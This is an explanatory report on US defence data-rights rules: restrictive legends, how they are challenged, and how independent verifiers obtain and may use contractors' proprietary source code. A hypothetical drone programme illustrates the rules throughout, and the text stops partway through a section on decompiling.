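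The definition of commercial software is broad. The software must have been developed for nongovernmental purposes or be in regular use for them, and the vendor must have sold, leased or licensed it to the public or offered to do so. Software not yet on the market also qualifies if it will be available by the contract's delivery date, as does software that needs only minor modification to meet the government's requirements.

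The exception exists mainly to attract sellers. The department states this purpose in the parallel rule on technical data for commercial products, which is meant to encourage companies to offer such products for military use. A vendor with thousands of private customers may earn little from the military, and it might reasonably decline to sell to the Pentagon if that meant exposing the source code on which all its other sales depend. The government would then have to pay for a custom program, which could cost more and would have fewer users to find its faults.

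Companies made a similar case when the Department of Defense wrote its 2023 rule, arguing that section 4576 refers only to noncommercial software and that applying it to commercial products would make those products harder to obtain and keep new suppliers away. The department replied that nothing in the statute prevents officials from considering the same needs when they buy commercial software. It also pointed out that the statute covers "all software" needed to build and test a noncommercial program, which can include commercial components. But it kept the ban on demanding unpublished information. Under the 2026 text, officials should still consider whether they need a commercial program's source code, but they cannot require the vendor to provide it.

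The objection on grounds of independent review is that a public licence reflects what ordinary customers want. A farmer who uses a mapping program to survey fields can tolerate an occasional error that would be dangerous in a military drone flying over a town. The farmer has no reason to pay for source code or for an outside firm's right to study it, so the standard licence may provide neither. A program's popularity with private customers is some evidence of its quality, but only for the ways those customers use it.

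The government also lacks the minimum rights in commercial software that it holds in technical data for commercial products. Under clause 252.227-7990, officials can give those data to a covered government support contractor without the owner's permission. For commercial software, whether the same firm may see any of it depends on the vendor's licence. This difference will matter for AI models that developers sell to the public.

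The government can negotiate for more. A programme office could offer to pay for a supervised review of the source code at the vendor's premises, but the vendor can refuse. The office would then have to test the program from the outside, buy from someone else or do without the review.

The exception could also cover the drone's navigation module, which the worked example treated as noncommercial. If the subcontractor's sales to other aircraft makers count as sales to the public, and the module needs only minor changes for use in the drone, the company could argue that the module is commercial software. The government would then lose its restricted rights, and the verifier would depend on the licence the company gives its other customers. The programme office should settle whether the module is commercial before it signs the contract.

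## Restrictive legends and how they are challenged

Nobody can tell from a source file who paid for it, so contractors must claim their restrictions both in a list submitted with the bid and in a restrictive legend, the prescribed notice on whatever they deliver. Officials rely on the legend when they decide whether a verifier may have the file.

For example, the subcontractor says it wrote the drone's sensor filter, a routine inside the control module, entirely at its own expense. If that is true, the government holds restricted rights in the filter. If the government paid directly for part of the work under the drone contract, it holds government purpose rights, which allow a much wider release.

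### The list in the bid

Under provision 252.227-7992 (formerly 7017), bidders list the technical data and software that they expect to deliver with restrictions, as far as they know at the time, including restrictions claimed by their subcontractors. Each entry gives the item, the basis for the restriction, the licence claimed and the claimant's name. The entry for the sensor filter would give its source code as the item, development exclusively at private expense as the basis, restricted rights as the licence, and the subcontractor's name. A bidder with nothing to restrict writes "none".

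A bidder that omits the list gets a chance to supply it, and becomes ineligible only if it still doesn't provide it. When comparing bids, officials may consider how the restrictions would affect the government, so a competitor offering broader rights in its own filter could have an advantage. Officials may not bar a company from offering a product merely because the company is entitled to restrict the software or data.

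Officials attach the winner's list of claimed restrictions to the contract. Under the Department of War text, this does not mean that the government has accepted the claims, but the contractor may not put a restrictive legend on anything missing from the list. The contractor can add items after the award if it has new information or left something out by accident, unless the omission would have materially affected the choice of winner. If technical data arrive with a restrictive legend that is not on the list, the government can treat the delivery as deficient and withhold payment.

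Contracting officers are supposed to resolve doubts about these claims before awarding the contract, and they can ask the bidder for supporting information. The claims are probably easiest to dispute at this stage. However, if the bidder has not yet written the file, there are no accounting records to check.

### The legend on the file

The DFARS has prescribed specific legends since 1995, according to Taft's *Legending Your Technical Data May Differ for Government and Third Parties*. Clause 252.227-7989 now authorises one legend each for restricted rights, limited rights, government purpose rights and specially negotiated licences. Contractors may also use an ordinary copyright notice or a legend from an earlier contract whose restrictions still apply.

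The contractor puts the legend on the transmittal document or storage container and on each printed page that contains restricted material. If only part of a page is restricted, the contractor circles, underlines or otherwise marks that part. Files sent directly between computers must contain a notice. Software that might run in combat may not delay its operation to display a legend unless the contracting officer agrees in writing.

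The restricted-rights legend begins with the contract number and the contractor's name and address. It then states that the contract's software licence restricts what the government may do with the software, that anyone who copies any part of the software must also copy the notice, and that anyone outside the government who has received access must promptly notify the contractor.

A verifier who receives the sensor filter must therefore keep the notice on every copy, including extracts in its working papers, and tell the subcontractor that it has the code. The legend does not list the permitted uses, so the verifier has to find them in the licence clause and its own contract or NDA. The government purpose legend also gives the date the restrictions end.

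The 2026 restricted-rights legend mistakenly cites clause 252.227-7014, a number that the same document leaves empty. A company using the legend must either copy it exactly and cite a clause that is not in the contract, or correct the number and depart from the prescribed wording. Most contracting officers would presumably accept either version, but the parties would do well to agree on one before delivery.

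### Missing and nonconforming legends

Suppose the subcontractor delivers the sensor filter on 1 March 2029 and forgets the legend. The government may then presume that it has unlimited rights and can release the code to anyone. The subcontractor has six months to ask for permission to add the legend at its own expense, unless the contracting officer extends the period. It must show that the omission was accidental and that the restriction is justified, and accept in writing that the government is not liable for anything that happened to the code because the legend was missing.

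While the request is pending, the contracting officer should avoid releasing the file as far as practicable. Permission is appropriate only if the code has stayed inside the government or been released with restrictions on further use and disclosure. A programme office that had already sent the unmarked filter to a verifier without an NDA could therefore have prevented the company from correcting the mistake, even if the verifier had not shown the code to anyone.

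A nonconforming legend is one that the contract does not authorise, such as a company's usual "confidential and proprietary" stamp. The contracting officer notifies the company, which has 60 days to remove or correct the legend. If the company does not, the government may ignore the legend or correct it at the company's expense. Until the legend is corrected, officials may use the file as if it carried the right one. If the company stamped the sensor filter "do not disclose", the government could still send it to a verifier for a purpose that restricted rights allow.

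### Challenging an unjustified legend

In an unjustified legend, the contractor uses the authorised wording but claims restrictions it is not entitled to, for example by putting a restricted-rights legend on software with mixed funding. The contractor and the contracting officer can agree to correct the legend at any time. If they disagree, clause 252.227-7997 (formerly 7019 and 7037) sets out a formal challenge process.

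The contracting officer needs reasonable grounds to doubt the restriction, even to ask the company for information about its claim. Wanting broader rights is not enough. If the sensor filter's revision history showed that engineers assigned to the drone project wrote most of the filter in 2027, the officer would have grounds to ask. The history would not settle the matter, because the company might have charged the engineers' hours to its research pool.

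The contracting officer can request an explanation and records before issuing a challenge, or issue the challenge immediately. If the company does not answer a request about software, the officer has reasonable grounds to doubt the restriction. For technical data, if the officer has first asked for information, the clause also requires that keeping the restriction would make it impracticable to buy the item competitively later. A programme office that needed the sensor's design data only for a safety review might struggle to meet this condition.

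The challenge notice must give specific grounds. The company then has 60 days to justify the restriction with its records, or longer if it shows in writing that it needs more time. It can rely on a decision from the previous three years that upheld an identical restriction.

If the company does not respond, the contracting officer decides against it as soon as practicable. If it responds, the officer has 60 days after receiving the answer to issue a final decision, but can extend this period by notifying the company. A company that loses has 90 days to appeal to an agency board of contract appeals, sue in the Court of Federal Claims, or give notice that it intends to sue there. If it gives notice, it must sue within a year of the decision.

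If the company loses its appeal or suit and the restriction was not substantially justified, the company normally pays the government's review costs and legal expenses. If the government loses, it pays the company's legal expenses only if it did not bring the challenge in good faith.

The government generally has six years from final payment or delivery, whichever is later, to challenge a restriction. If it made the final payment on the drone contract on 31 August 2030, it could challenge the legend on the sensor filter until 31 August 2036. There is no time limit if the material is publicly available, if the government or others received it without restriction, or if the contractor asserted the restriction fraudulently. Only a contracting officer's final decision or a ruling by a board or court can officially validate the legend, so the legend is not validated merely because the six years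 have passed.

### How long the government must honour a doubtful legend

The government normally remains bound by the restriction throughout the challenge. The table shows what would happen if the contracting officer challenged the sensor filter's legend on 1 April 2029, both sides took the full time allowed without extensions, and the officer decided against the company.

| Date | Stage | Days since the notice |
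|---|---|---|
| 1 April 2029 | The contracting officer sends the challenge notice | 0 |
| 31 May 2029 | The company's answer is due | 60 |
| 30 July 2029 | The contracting officer's decision is due | 120 |
| 28 October 2029 | The restriction ends if the company has not appealed, sued or given notice of a suit | 210 |
| 30 July 2030 | The restriction ends if the company gave notice but never sued | 485 |
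| No fixed date | A board or court finally disposes of the appeal or suit | Unknown |

Even if the company never replied and the contracting officer ruled on the day after the deadline, the government would have to honour the legend for about five months. If the company appealed or sued, the dispute could easily outlast the review. It could even outlast the government purpose rights at issue in the control module, whose five-year period ends on 1 March 2031. If the government won after that date, it would already be entitled to unlimited rights, but it would have treated the filter as restricted for the whole period.

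Once the contracting officer has issued a final decision, the agency head may authorise release without further delay if urgent or compelling circumstances make waiting impossible. The agency head must notify the company first and may not delegate the decision. The usual nondisclosure terms still bind the recipient, and the company can still claim damages if it eventually proves its legend valid. An agency head might well use this power after a series of crashes, but is less likely to for a routine review.

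A programme office should therefore plan the review as if the legend were correct. It can release the sensor filter for programme oversight under restricted rights, keep to the one-computer limit, and challenge the legend separately. If the office needs to run many simulations at once, buying the right to do so may be quicker than proving that it already has that right.

### The presumption for commercial products

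Contracting officers must presume that the developer of a commercial product paid for all its development. To challenge a restriction on technical data about such a product, they must explain in the notice why the presumption appears to be wrong and include enough information to support that explanation. If the developer does not respond, they cannot decide against it for that reason alone.

If the drone's sensor were a commercial product, the programme office might be able to support a challenge to the legend with an old research contract under which the government had paid for the prototype. Without such a record, the office would have little chance, because the company holds most of the accounts and does not have to produce them to win. If the sensor were noncommercial, the company would have to justify its legend.

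The presumption comes from a statute on technical data. Commercial software is governed by the vendor's licence, so evidence that the government paid for part of a commercial program would not by itself entitle a verifier to see the code.

### Boeing's notice to third parties

Boeing and the Air Force disputed whether a contractor could put a notice of its remaining rights on technical data in which the government has unlimited rights. Boeing had two contracts to develop radar systems for the F-15 fighter, as JD Supra reported, and had to give the government unlimited rights in the technical data it delivered. It marked every submission with a legend limiting what "non-U.S. government entities" could do with the data. According to the law firm Pillsbury, this wording matched none of the four restrictive legends that clause 7013 then allowed.

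The Air Force rejected the data, and the Armed Services Board of Contract Appeals agreed that the legend was nonconforming. When Boeing appealed, two business groups, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and the Professional Services Council, filed a joint brief supporting it. According to the Chamber's *Case Updates*, they asked the court to reverse an order that, in their view, stopped contractors from notifying third parties of the rights they had kept.

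The Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit vacated the board's decision on 21 December 2020. Justia's *Boeing Co. v. Secretary of the Air Force* (2020) explains that the court held the clause's marking rules applied only when a contractor tried to restrict the government's rights. Inside Government Contracts' *Technically Still Yours* (2020) points out that a notice to third parties would still be improper if its wording restricted what the government could lawfully do. The parties disagreed about whether Boeing's legend did this, and the court sent that question back to the board.

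The distinction may be hard to apply, because giving the data to other companies is one of the main uses of an unlimited licence. A small firm that reads Boeing's notice might decline a file that the government is entitled to share, or hire a lawyer before opening it. But a firm that obtains an unmarked copy without the government's permission might wrongly assume that nobody owns it.

The Department of War did not change the relevant wording in 2026. Clause 7989 still introduces its marking rules as a way to assert restrictions on "the Government's rights". It also keeps the definition of a nonconforming marking that appeared in the Department of Defense's *Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement; Technical Amendments* (2025). The court's interpretation therefore probably still applies, and it should extend to source code because one clause now covers both technical data and software.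 But the accompanying guidance still treats any marking the clauses do not prescribe as nonconforming, so an official who followed it literally could reject a notice like Boeing's.

A verifier who finds such a notice on a file with unlimited rights should ask the programme office to confirm in writing that the government has authorised the release and the intended use. The verifier should then not need the owner's permission.

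### Over-marking and the cost of a mistake

In the Federal Register of 14 January 2026, the Defense Department estimated that its data-rights rules require 75,250 businesses and other institutions to submit 378,035 responses a year, taking 454,899 hours, or about six hours per respondent. The estimate covers lists, legends, records that justify restrictions, NDAs, and the identification of material that a bidder has already delivered under another contract. It uses the old clause numbers because the department published it shortly before the 2026 text took effect.

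The department published a higher estimate on 27 March, according to PolicyRisk's *Defense Department Reviews Technical Data Rights Paperwork* (2026). The number of respondents fell to 46,534, but the total rose to 703,325 hours, or about 15 hours each. The large difference between estimates made ten weeks apart suggests the department does not know the burden very precisely. The burden could also vary widely around either average, since a company with one privately funded manual has much less to mark than one with thousands of source files.

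Officials have reason to complain that contractors put restrictive legends on too much data. A company can add a legend in seconds, but the government may need seven months or more to remove it. However, the high rejection rate for F/A-18 data deliveries does not measure how often companies claim rights they do not have, because it counts harmless formatting errors along with excessive claims.

Contractors also have good reason to mark a file when they are unsure whether it qualifies. If the subcontractor wrongly marks the sensor filter, it will probably only have to correct the legend, and it risks paying the government's costs only if it contests the challenge and loses. If it omits a legend it was entitled to use, a competitor could obtain the code before anyone notices. It must keep written procedures and records to ensure that it uses legends properly, but these do not remove the incentive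 to mark doubtful files.

Larger penalties for unjustified legends would discourage false claims, but they could also frighten a small company with incomplete financial records into giving up valid claims. More time to correct a missing legend would help only if the government had not already released the code outside the government without restrictions.

For independent review, an unnecessary restricted-rights legend on software is usually less harmful than a missing one. Officials can still release the software for oversight, so the verifier can read the code but has less freedom to run and share it. An unnecessary limited-rights legend on design data is more serious because the government can release those data for fewer purposes. A missing legend gives the verifier more freedom than it needs and leaves the owner with less protection. A programme office could reduce the risk from missing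 legends through a clause in the verifier's contract requiring it to treat all source code as restricted for six months after delivery, even if the code has no legend. The review could then begin immediately, and the owner would still have time to add the missing legend.

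## How support contractors get access and what they must promise

Officials can use the legend on a file to work out whether an outside firm may have it. Firms get access to privately funded material mainly through the exception for covered government support contractors, who do not need the owner's consent but must accept duties that protect the owner.

### Why Congress created the exception

Until 2009 the law made no provision for support contractors to use limited-rights data, according to the Department of Defense's *Government Support Contractor Access to Technical Data* (2013). The government could use such data only in-house, apart from emergency repair and a few other exceptions. Support contractors did not count as in-house, even if their engineers worked beside officials every day.

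Congress added an exception in section 821 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2010, which became law on 28 October 2009. It lets a covered support contractor see and use any technical data delivered under a contract, but only to give the government independent and impartial advice or technical assistance on overseeing the programme concerned. In return, the data's owner can require the contractor to sign a nondisclosure agreement.

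The department implemented section 821 in the DFARS through an interim rule on 2 March 2011 and a final rule on 22 May 2013. The section covers only technical data, but the department extended the exception to restricted-rights software, so a verifier's access to source code is authorized only by the regulation, not the statute. The final rule also clarified that a support contractor may do no more with restricted software than the government may.

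Because these clauses cross-reference one another, an edit to one part can accidentally change another. When the department renumbered its definitions in the interim rule, it mistakenly made government purpose rights the minimum a company could grant in a specially negotiated licence. It corrected the error almost a year later, in February 2012.

### What companies objected to

Only four respondents commented on the interim rule, but they raised most of the problems that an owner would worry about today.

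Two of them wanted the owner to receive notice and a signed NDA before the support contractor saw anything. They argued that otherwise the owner would lose the chance to enforce its rights, and the firm would have little reason to sign afterwards. The department replied that the firm's government contract must already contain clause 252.227-7994 (then numbered 7025), which binds the firm from the start and lets the owner sue over a breach. This addresses the legal concern but does not help an owner that would have objected to the particular firm, because the owner may first hear of the review after the firm's engineers have read the code.

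The sharpest disagreement was over the interim rule's ban on adding terms to the direct NDA unless both sides agreed. Two respondents predicted that support contractors would "balk" at ordinary industry NDAs, which usually contain terms missing from the clause, and that the clause alone would not make a legally sufficient document. The department kept the limit, answering that an NDA implementing the clause would be legally sufficient and that the two companies could still negotiate further terms.

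The limit stops an owner from using the NDA to block a review it dislikes. Without it, the owner could demand terms the verifier would probably refuse, such as a $50 million penalty for any leak. But the limit also lets a verifier turn down reasonable requests, such as to read the code only on computers with no internet connection.

Another proposal would have let owners use the department's standalone use and nondisclosure agreement instead of a direct NDA. The department rejected this because the standalone form omits the special restrictions on support contractors and is for recipients whose contracts lack the clause.

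One respondent wanted the support contractor to notify the owner on first access and every year afterwards. The department set a 30-day deadline for the first notice and rejected the annual one as too burdensome. The support contractor therefore has to notify the owner only once, however long it keeps the code.

The department accepted a suggestion to state explicitly that a firm must bind its employees to secrecy. It thought the clause already implied this duty, but it added a paragraph in case anyone overlooked it.

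Two respondents also objected that a support contractor could pass material to an undefined "authorized person". The department changed the phrase to "a person authorized to receive restricted rights computer software", with a matching phrase for limited-rights data. The new wording is more specific but still does not specify who authorises that person. The 2026 definition of restricted rights reuses the phrase, so it remains doubtful whether other firms can use the oversight route.

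### Who counts as a covered support contractor

Under the Department of War text, the contract's primary purpose must be to give independent and impartial advice or technical assistance directly to the government, to support its management and oversight of a programme. A contract mainly to supply an end item, or a service that itself accomplishes part of the programme, does not qualify.

The primary-purpose test applies to the contract, not the firm's main business. A company that earns most of its income writing software could qualify under a contract to review another company's software. But the advice must go directly to the government. If the drone's manufacturer hired a verifier to check its subcontractor's code, the verifier would not qualify, however independent it was, and would need the subcontractor's agreement.

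The firm also must not be affiliated with the prime contractor, a first-tier subcontractor (one that deals directly with the prime contractor), or a direct competitor of either in the type of product or service that the programme involves. In the drone case, the small company that wrote the navigation module is a first-tier subcontractor. A verifier that shares an owner with the manufacturer, the small company or a rival maker of flight-control software would fail this test.

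Companies further down the supply chain get less protection. Suppose the small company had bought a mapping library from a specialist supplier. That supplier is in the second tier, so the definition would let one of its direct competitors examine the library if the competitor had no link to the manufacturer, the small company or their rivals. A respondent pointed out in 2013 that support contractors could have affiliations with lower-tier suppliers. The department answered that the statute permitted such affiliations, and that the NDA and the conflict-of-interest rules would prevent competitive harm. These safeguards give the supplier some protection, but it still has to trust a firm that Congress would have excluded if the supplier had dealt directly with the manufacturer.

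Finally, the firm must receive the material under a contract containing clause 7994. The 2026 rewrite made this condition easier to miss. DFARS's *Limitations on the Use or Disclosure of Government-Furnished Information* (2023), the clause's previous version, refers to separate instructions for using it in the technical data and software subparts. The merged 2026 text directs officials to insert the clause when they expect to provide technical data with another company's restrictive legend, but does not mention software. An official hiring a verifier to read only source code could follow that instruction literally and omit the clause, which would disqualify the verifier. The programme office should include the clause in every review contract.

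### Whether an IV&V firm qualifies

An independent verification and validation (IV&V) firm should normally qualify as a support contractor if the government hires it directly to examine software and report what it finds. The Department of War's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 9* (2026) lists IV&V as an example of "systems engineering and technical assistance" in its conflict-of-interest rules. Although that list serves a different purpose, it is strong evidence that IV&V counts as technical assistance.

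The case is weaker if the same contract pays the firm to rewrite faulty code, because repair is a service that helps accomplish the programme. If repairs made up most of the work, the firm would probably fail the primary-purpose test. The programme office could avoid the argument by hiring someone else for the repairs.

A firm may stop qualifying during the review. If a rival of the small company bought the verifier, for example, the verifier would no longer fit the definition, and the office should stop sending it restricted files. The clause would still limit what the verifier could do with the files it already had, but would not require it to return them.

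A firm that does not qualify can still receive code with unlimited or government purpose rights, but it will nearly always need the owner's permission to receive limited-rights design data. To get restricted-rights software, it could argue that it is otherwise authorised to help with oversight, or the government could hire it to repair the code.

A firm that uses the repair route does not have to be independent of the owner's competitors, and it avoids the additional duties that the clause imposes on covered support contractors. In 2013 the department dismissed a similar concern because a firm outside the definition could not receive proprietary material as a support contractor. That largely answers the concern for technical data. With software, however, a firm with links to the small company's rivals might lawfully receive the navigation module to fix it. Oddly, that firm would owe the small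 company fewer promises than an independent firm hired only to read the module. The conflict-of-interest rules might stop the government from choosing such a firm, but the definition of restricted rights would not.

### The duties in clause 252.227-7994

Any contractor that receives another company's limited-rights data or restricted-rights software under the clause may use it only to perform its own contract, and may not show it to unauthorised people. Paragraph (b)(5) adds duties for covered support contractors, and these duties have hardly changed since 2023. The same duties apply to protected small-business research data and to technical data with a commercial restrictive legend. If the parties have negotiated a special licence, its terms decide which of the duties apply. Paragraph (b)(5) does not cover material with government purpose rights.

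The clause covers material the verifier receives from the government. If the small company keeps its code on its own servers and lets the verifier read it there, the verifier has arguably received nothing from the government, and the two companies would need their own agreement.

The verifier may use the material only to advise the government on overseeing the programme to which it relates, "as stated in this contract". The contract's description of the work therefore sets the limits of the review. If it mentions only flight safety, the small company could object when the verifier looks for security holes. The verifier also could not use the navigation module to improve its own testing tools or to review a different drone that carries the same module.

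*No use in competition.* The verifier may not use the material to compete for any contract, public or private. It may still bid against the small company, as long as it does not use what it learned from the code. The ban is hard to enforce because the engineers will remember what they read. One respondent also worried that a firm that was not competing could use proprietary data to steer the government's buying plans towards its own interests. The department relied on the conflict-of-interest rules to prevent that.

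The firm must take "all reasonable steps" to prevent unauthorised release or disclosure. The clause lists no specific measures, so if the programme office wants encryption, a locked room or a record of who opened each file, it should specify them in the verifier's contract.

The verifier must ensure that the company named in the legend learns of the access within 30 days after it begins. The government must also notify the owner before it releases limited-rights data, such as a sensor design, to the verifier. The rules on restricted-rights software set no such deadline for releases to support contractors, so the owner of source code may not learn of the review until a month after it starts.

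The verifier must sign an NDA directly with the owner if the owner asks for one. The NDA must reflect the restrictions in the clause and can add other terms only if both companies agree. The owner can waive the NDA in writing. Access does not depend on the signature, so the owner cannot delay a review by refusing to agree on the wording.

The firm also acknowledges that a breach could lead to government penalties and a lawsuit by the owner.

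### Binding the employees

Before any employees see the material, the verifier must ensure that they are under use and nondisclosure obligations consistent with clause 7994. This duty applies to every contractor working under the clause, not only to covered support contractors. The clause does not prescribe a form for these obligations, but a signed agreement with each employee is the obvious choice. The government-wide rules on personal conflicts of interest already require one from each employee they cover, according to Schwabe's *FAR Council Finalizes Revisions to Parts 3, 17, 27 and 45*.

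The Department of War's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 3* (2026) bars the department from awarding a contract to a company whose confidentiality agreements restrict employees from lawfully reporting waste, fraud or abuse on a defence contract to the department's designated investigators. A contractor also may not punish an employee for disclosing what the employee reasonably believes is evidence of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Protected disclosures include those made to members of Congress, inspectors general, the Government Accountability Office and the defence officials who oversee the contract. No employment agreement can waive this protection.

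An engineer who believed the navigation module would make drones crash over a town could therefore go to the inspector general if the programme office ignored the finding. The list of recipients does not include journalists. These protections do not cover disclosures about work for the intelligence agencies, and they do not create any new right to disclose classified information.

### The standalone agreement

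A recipient whose contract lacks clause 7994 must sign the standalone use and nondisclosure agreement at DFARS 227.7103-7 before receiving any restricted file. If the material carries government purpose rights and the recipient is already a contractor, officials are to add the clause to its contract instead of using the agreement.

| | Clause 7994, for a covered support contractor | Standalone agreement |
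|---|---|---|
| Who signs | The verifier, through its government contract; the verifier and the owner also sign an NDA if the owner wants one | An authorised representative of the recipient |
| Scope for restricted-rights software | Advice on overseeing the programme, as stated in the contract | Work under the contract whose number appears in the form |
| Scope for limited-rights data | The same | Only what the government specifies in an attachment |
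| Use in competing for contracts | Expressly forbidden | No separate ban, but the limits on scope apply |
| Notice to the owner | Within 30 days of access or use | Promptly after signing, with details of the material and the office supplying it |
| Security | All reasonable steps | Operating procedures and physical security measures |
| Employees | Bound to secrecy before they get access | No separate duty |
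| Copies | No duty to destroy them | Destroyed within 30 days after the agreement's end date, with notice to the owner |

The most surprising difference is in the last row, on destroying copies. The form requires recipients to destroy every copy and to make anyone they gave the material to do the same. The clause places no such duty on a covered support contractor, which may have studied the code for years. The owner can ask for one in the direct NDA, but the contractor may refuse because it is an additional term. A careful programme office would solve the problem by writing a destruction date into the support contract.

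The form is also a poor fit for a reviewer without a government contract. A university researcher who offered to check the navigation module for free would have no contract number to enter, and the form allows the use of restricted-rights software only to perform a numbered contract.

### A worked example

Suppose the small company delivers the source code of its navigation module on 1 March 2029 with a restricted-rights legend. On 2 April, the programme office hires the verifier to advise on the safety and security of the drone's software, under a two-year contract that contains clause 7994.

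The verifier's engineers sign their employee agreements on 13 April and open the code on 16 April. The verifier must make sure the small company is notified of this access by 16 May. It sends a notice on 10 May, and the small company replies with a draft NDA. The draft repeats the restrictions in the clause, requires the verifier to destroy its copies within 30 days after the contract ends, and bans the verifier from all flight-control work for two years.

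The verifier must accept the clause's restrictions. It agrees to destroy the copies, which it won't need after the review, but rejects the ban. The engineers can continue reading even if the small company keeps arguing.

The manufacturer has a separate claim to protection because it designed the airframe with its own money. The verifier needs the limited-rights design data to check how the software responds to a stall. The programme office notifies the manufacturer before releasing the data. The verifier must also notify the manufacturer within 30 days of opening the data, and the manufacturer may ask the verifier to sign an NDA with it. If 40 suppliers each had restricted material in the drone, the verifier could have to send 40 notices and sign 40 NDAs.

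Although the manufacturer is the prime contractor, it has no right to see the navigation code through the verifier. The verifier needs the small company's written permission to show the manufacturer a faulty passage.

The control module, which the government partly funded, carries government purpose rights until 1 March 2031. Paragraph (b)(5) does not apply to it, so the verifier does not have to give the 30-day notice or sign a direct NDA. The verifier could also use the control module, but not the navigation module, to prepare a bid for other government work. An engineer who works on both modules has to follow a different set of rules for each.

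In 2030 the verifier decides to start selling flight controllers. The clause allows this as long as the verifier does not use the restricted code. But the verifier is now a direct competitor of a first-tier subcontractor, so it probably no longer fits the definition of a covered support contractor. The programme office should find another firm to review the next version of the navigation module.

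### Conflict-of-interest rules after the 2026 overhaul

The government also has to ask whether a firm's other business could distort its advice or give it an unfair advantage. Lawyers call this an organisational conflict of interest and divide it into three types:

- unequal access to information, where a firm learns a rival's secrets through one government contract and could exploit them in a later competition;
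- impaired objectivity, where a firm has to judge its own work or an affiliate's;
- biased ground rules, where a firm helps to write the requirements for a contract that it then tries to win.

Steptoe's *FAR Council Issues Proposed OCI FAR Rule* points out that these types come from a 1995 GAO decision and that the FAR implied them without stating them. In 2022 Congress ordered the FAR Council to add them to the regulation, with definitions and examples. The council proposed a rule on 15 January 2025 (Federal Register, 2025). The rule would also have moved the subject from Part 9, on contractors' qualifications, to Part 3, on improper business practices.

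The overhaul's revised Part 3 did not adopt the proposal, according to Fox Rothschild's *Revolutionary FAR Overhaul*, and the council left it for a separate rulemaking. The case was still on the regulatory agenda published in the Federal Register (2025) on 22 September. A year later, the council included Part 9 in its second batch of proposed overhaul rules, according to Wiley's *FAR Overhaul Rulemaking* (2026). Defence contracting officers use the revised FAR Part 9 and the department's supplement to it, both in force since 17 February 2026, until final rules replace them.

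For access to another company's technical data or software, the supplement relies on clause 7994, which it still cites by its old number. It notes that owners may require direct NDAs, and that the contracting officer need not obtain copies or check that they were properly executed. This continues a 2013 decision, when the department stopped requiring support contractors to supply copies on request because the paperwork outweighed the benefit. The arrangement saves officials time, but a programme office may not know whether its verifier has promised the owner something that would obstruct the review, such as a limit on which engineers may take part.

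Stricter rules apply to major defence acquisition programmes, the department's largest development and procurement projects. These rules treat IV&V as systems engineering and technical assistance. A verifier's contract on such a programme must therefore bar the firm and its affiliates from working as a contractor or major subcontractor on the development or production of a weapon system under that programme. A subcontract is major if it is worth at least $55 million. A smaller one is also major if it is worth at least 10 percent of the contract above it and meets the threshold at which contractors must certify their cost data.

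Nobody can waive the ban, but the head of the contracting activity can make an exception if the department needs the firm's particular expertise and the firm can still give objective advice under an agreed plan. The head must make this decision personally.

Without the ban, a verifier that hoped to replace the small company would have a reason to exaggerate faults in its code. But the engineers best able to judge flight-control software often work for companies that build it, and those companies may turn down a much smaller review contract to keep their chance at the production work. The department's general policy is to avoid restrictions that shrink the field of bidders unnecessarily, but here the exception is the only flexibility it has.

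The conflict rules can allow a subcontract that would disqualify a firm as a covered support contractor. On a $1 billion contract, a $5 million subcontract would not be major, so the ban would not prevent the verifier from taking it. But if the subcontract came directly from the prime contractor, the verifier would become a first-tier subcontractor and would no longer qualify. A firm has to check both the conflict rules and the definition before it accepts other work on the programme.

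The supplement also has a section on conflicts of interest in consulting services, which implements a provision of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2024. It targets ties to certain foreign entities, including the Chinese government and companies on US export-control lists. The section could apply to a verifier because "consulting services" includes most advisory and assistance services.

### Federally funded research centres

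Federally funded research and development centres carry out research and analysis for a government sponsor. On major programmes, the department must get advice on systems architecture and systems engineering from these centres or from other sources independent of the programme's contractor. This makes the centres natural candidates to review software that a commercial verifier would hesitate to take on.

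The requirement concerns who gives the advice and creates no separate right to proprietary files. The definitions of limited rights and restricted rights contain no exception for research centres, so a centre that wanted to read the navigation module without the small company's consent would normally rely on the support-contractor route, with the same notice and duty to sign a direct NDA.

Most centres with no commercial parent or sister company should pass the affiliation test easily. The primary-purpose test could be harder. A centre that designs prototypes and reviews other companies' work under one broad contract may struggle to show that the contract is mainly for advice. A separate contract for the review, with clause 7994 in it, would give the centre a stronger claim to access.

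## What a verifier may do with the code, and what happens if it leaks

A verifier with lawful access to the small company's navigation module must still comply with the restricted-rights licence. The licence has different rules for reading, changing and running the source code, and the rules for running it are the strictest.

### Reading, changing and running the code

Static analysis examines code without running it, for example by searching for a calculation that could divide by zero. The Department of War definition lets a support contractor use, modify, reproduce and display restricted software for programme oversight, which clearly covers static analysis. It is less clear how many computers the verifier may use. The one-computer limit applies to a "computer program", and the definition of software lists source code separately from programs, so the verifier could argue that ten engineers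 may read the source on ten computers at once. The small company could answer that some source code is also a program because computers can run it directly.

The programme office can settle the point only in the developer's contract, because the limit on shared access applies unless "this contract" permits more, and those words refer to the developer's contract. A permission only in the verifier's contract would not bind the small company.

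In instrumented testing, engineers add instructions that record what happens inside a program as it runs. To investigate a sudden loss of altitude, for example, the verifier might make the navigation module log every altitude estimate. The definition permits this kind of modification, but the modified copy carries the same restrictions as the original. A firm that signed the standalone agreement is in a weaker position, because that form forbids it to "enhance" the software. Logging numbers hardly improves the product, but an unfriendly owner could claim that it does.

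The licence most obstructs ordinary verification work when the verifier wants to run many copies of the code at once. For example, 10,000 simulated flights of six minutes each would take 1,000 hours, or about six weeks, on one computer running in real time. Fifty computers would take 20 hours, but the verifier may not use them unless the small company has agreed. The licence also restricts access by more than one "central processing unit", so even a single workstation with two processors could breach it. Renting cloud servers would not avoid these restrictions, and it would put the code on the machines of a company that has no authority to hold it.

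The verifier could partly work around this by running the navigation module on one computer, recording the positions it calculates, and using the test harness to replay them into fifty copies of the control module. The government's broader rights in the harness and the control module allow that. But in a real flight, the control module moves the aircraft, which changes what the navigation module calculates next. The replayed positions would not change, so the tests would miss faults that arise only when the two modules interact.

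The licence allows a "reasonable number" of copies for backup and other permitted work, but doesn't give a figure. A verifier whose computers back up automatically every night could make 730 copies in two years. The contract should limit the number of copies and say how long the verifier may keep them.

### Decompiling and reverse engineering

Even with the source code, a verifier may want to reverse-engineer the compiled program, because the program on the aircraft could contain instructions that the source does not, or the small company might have delivered a library only in compiled form. Decompiling turns a compiled program back into something like source code, and disassembling lists its individual processor instructions.

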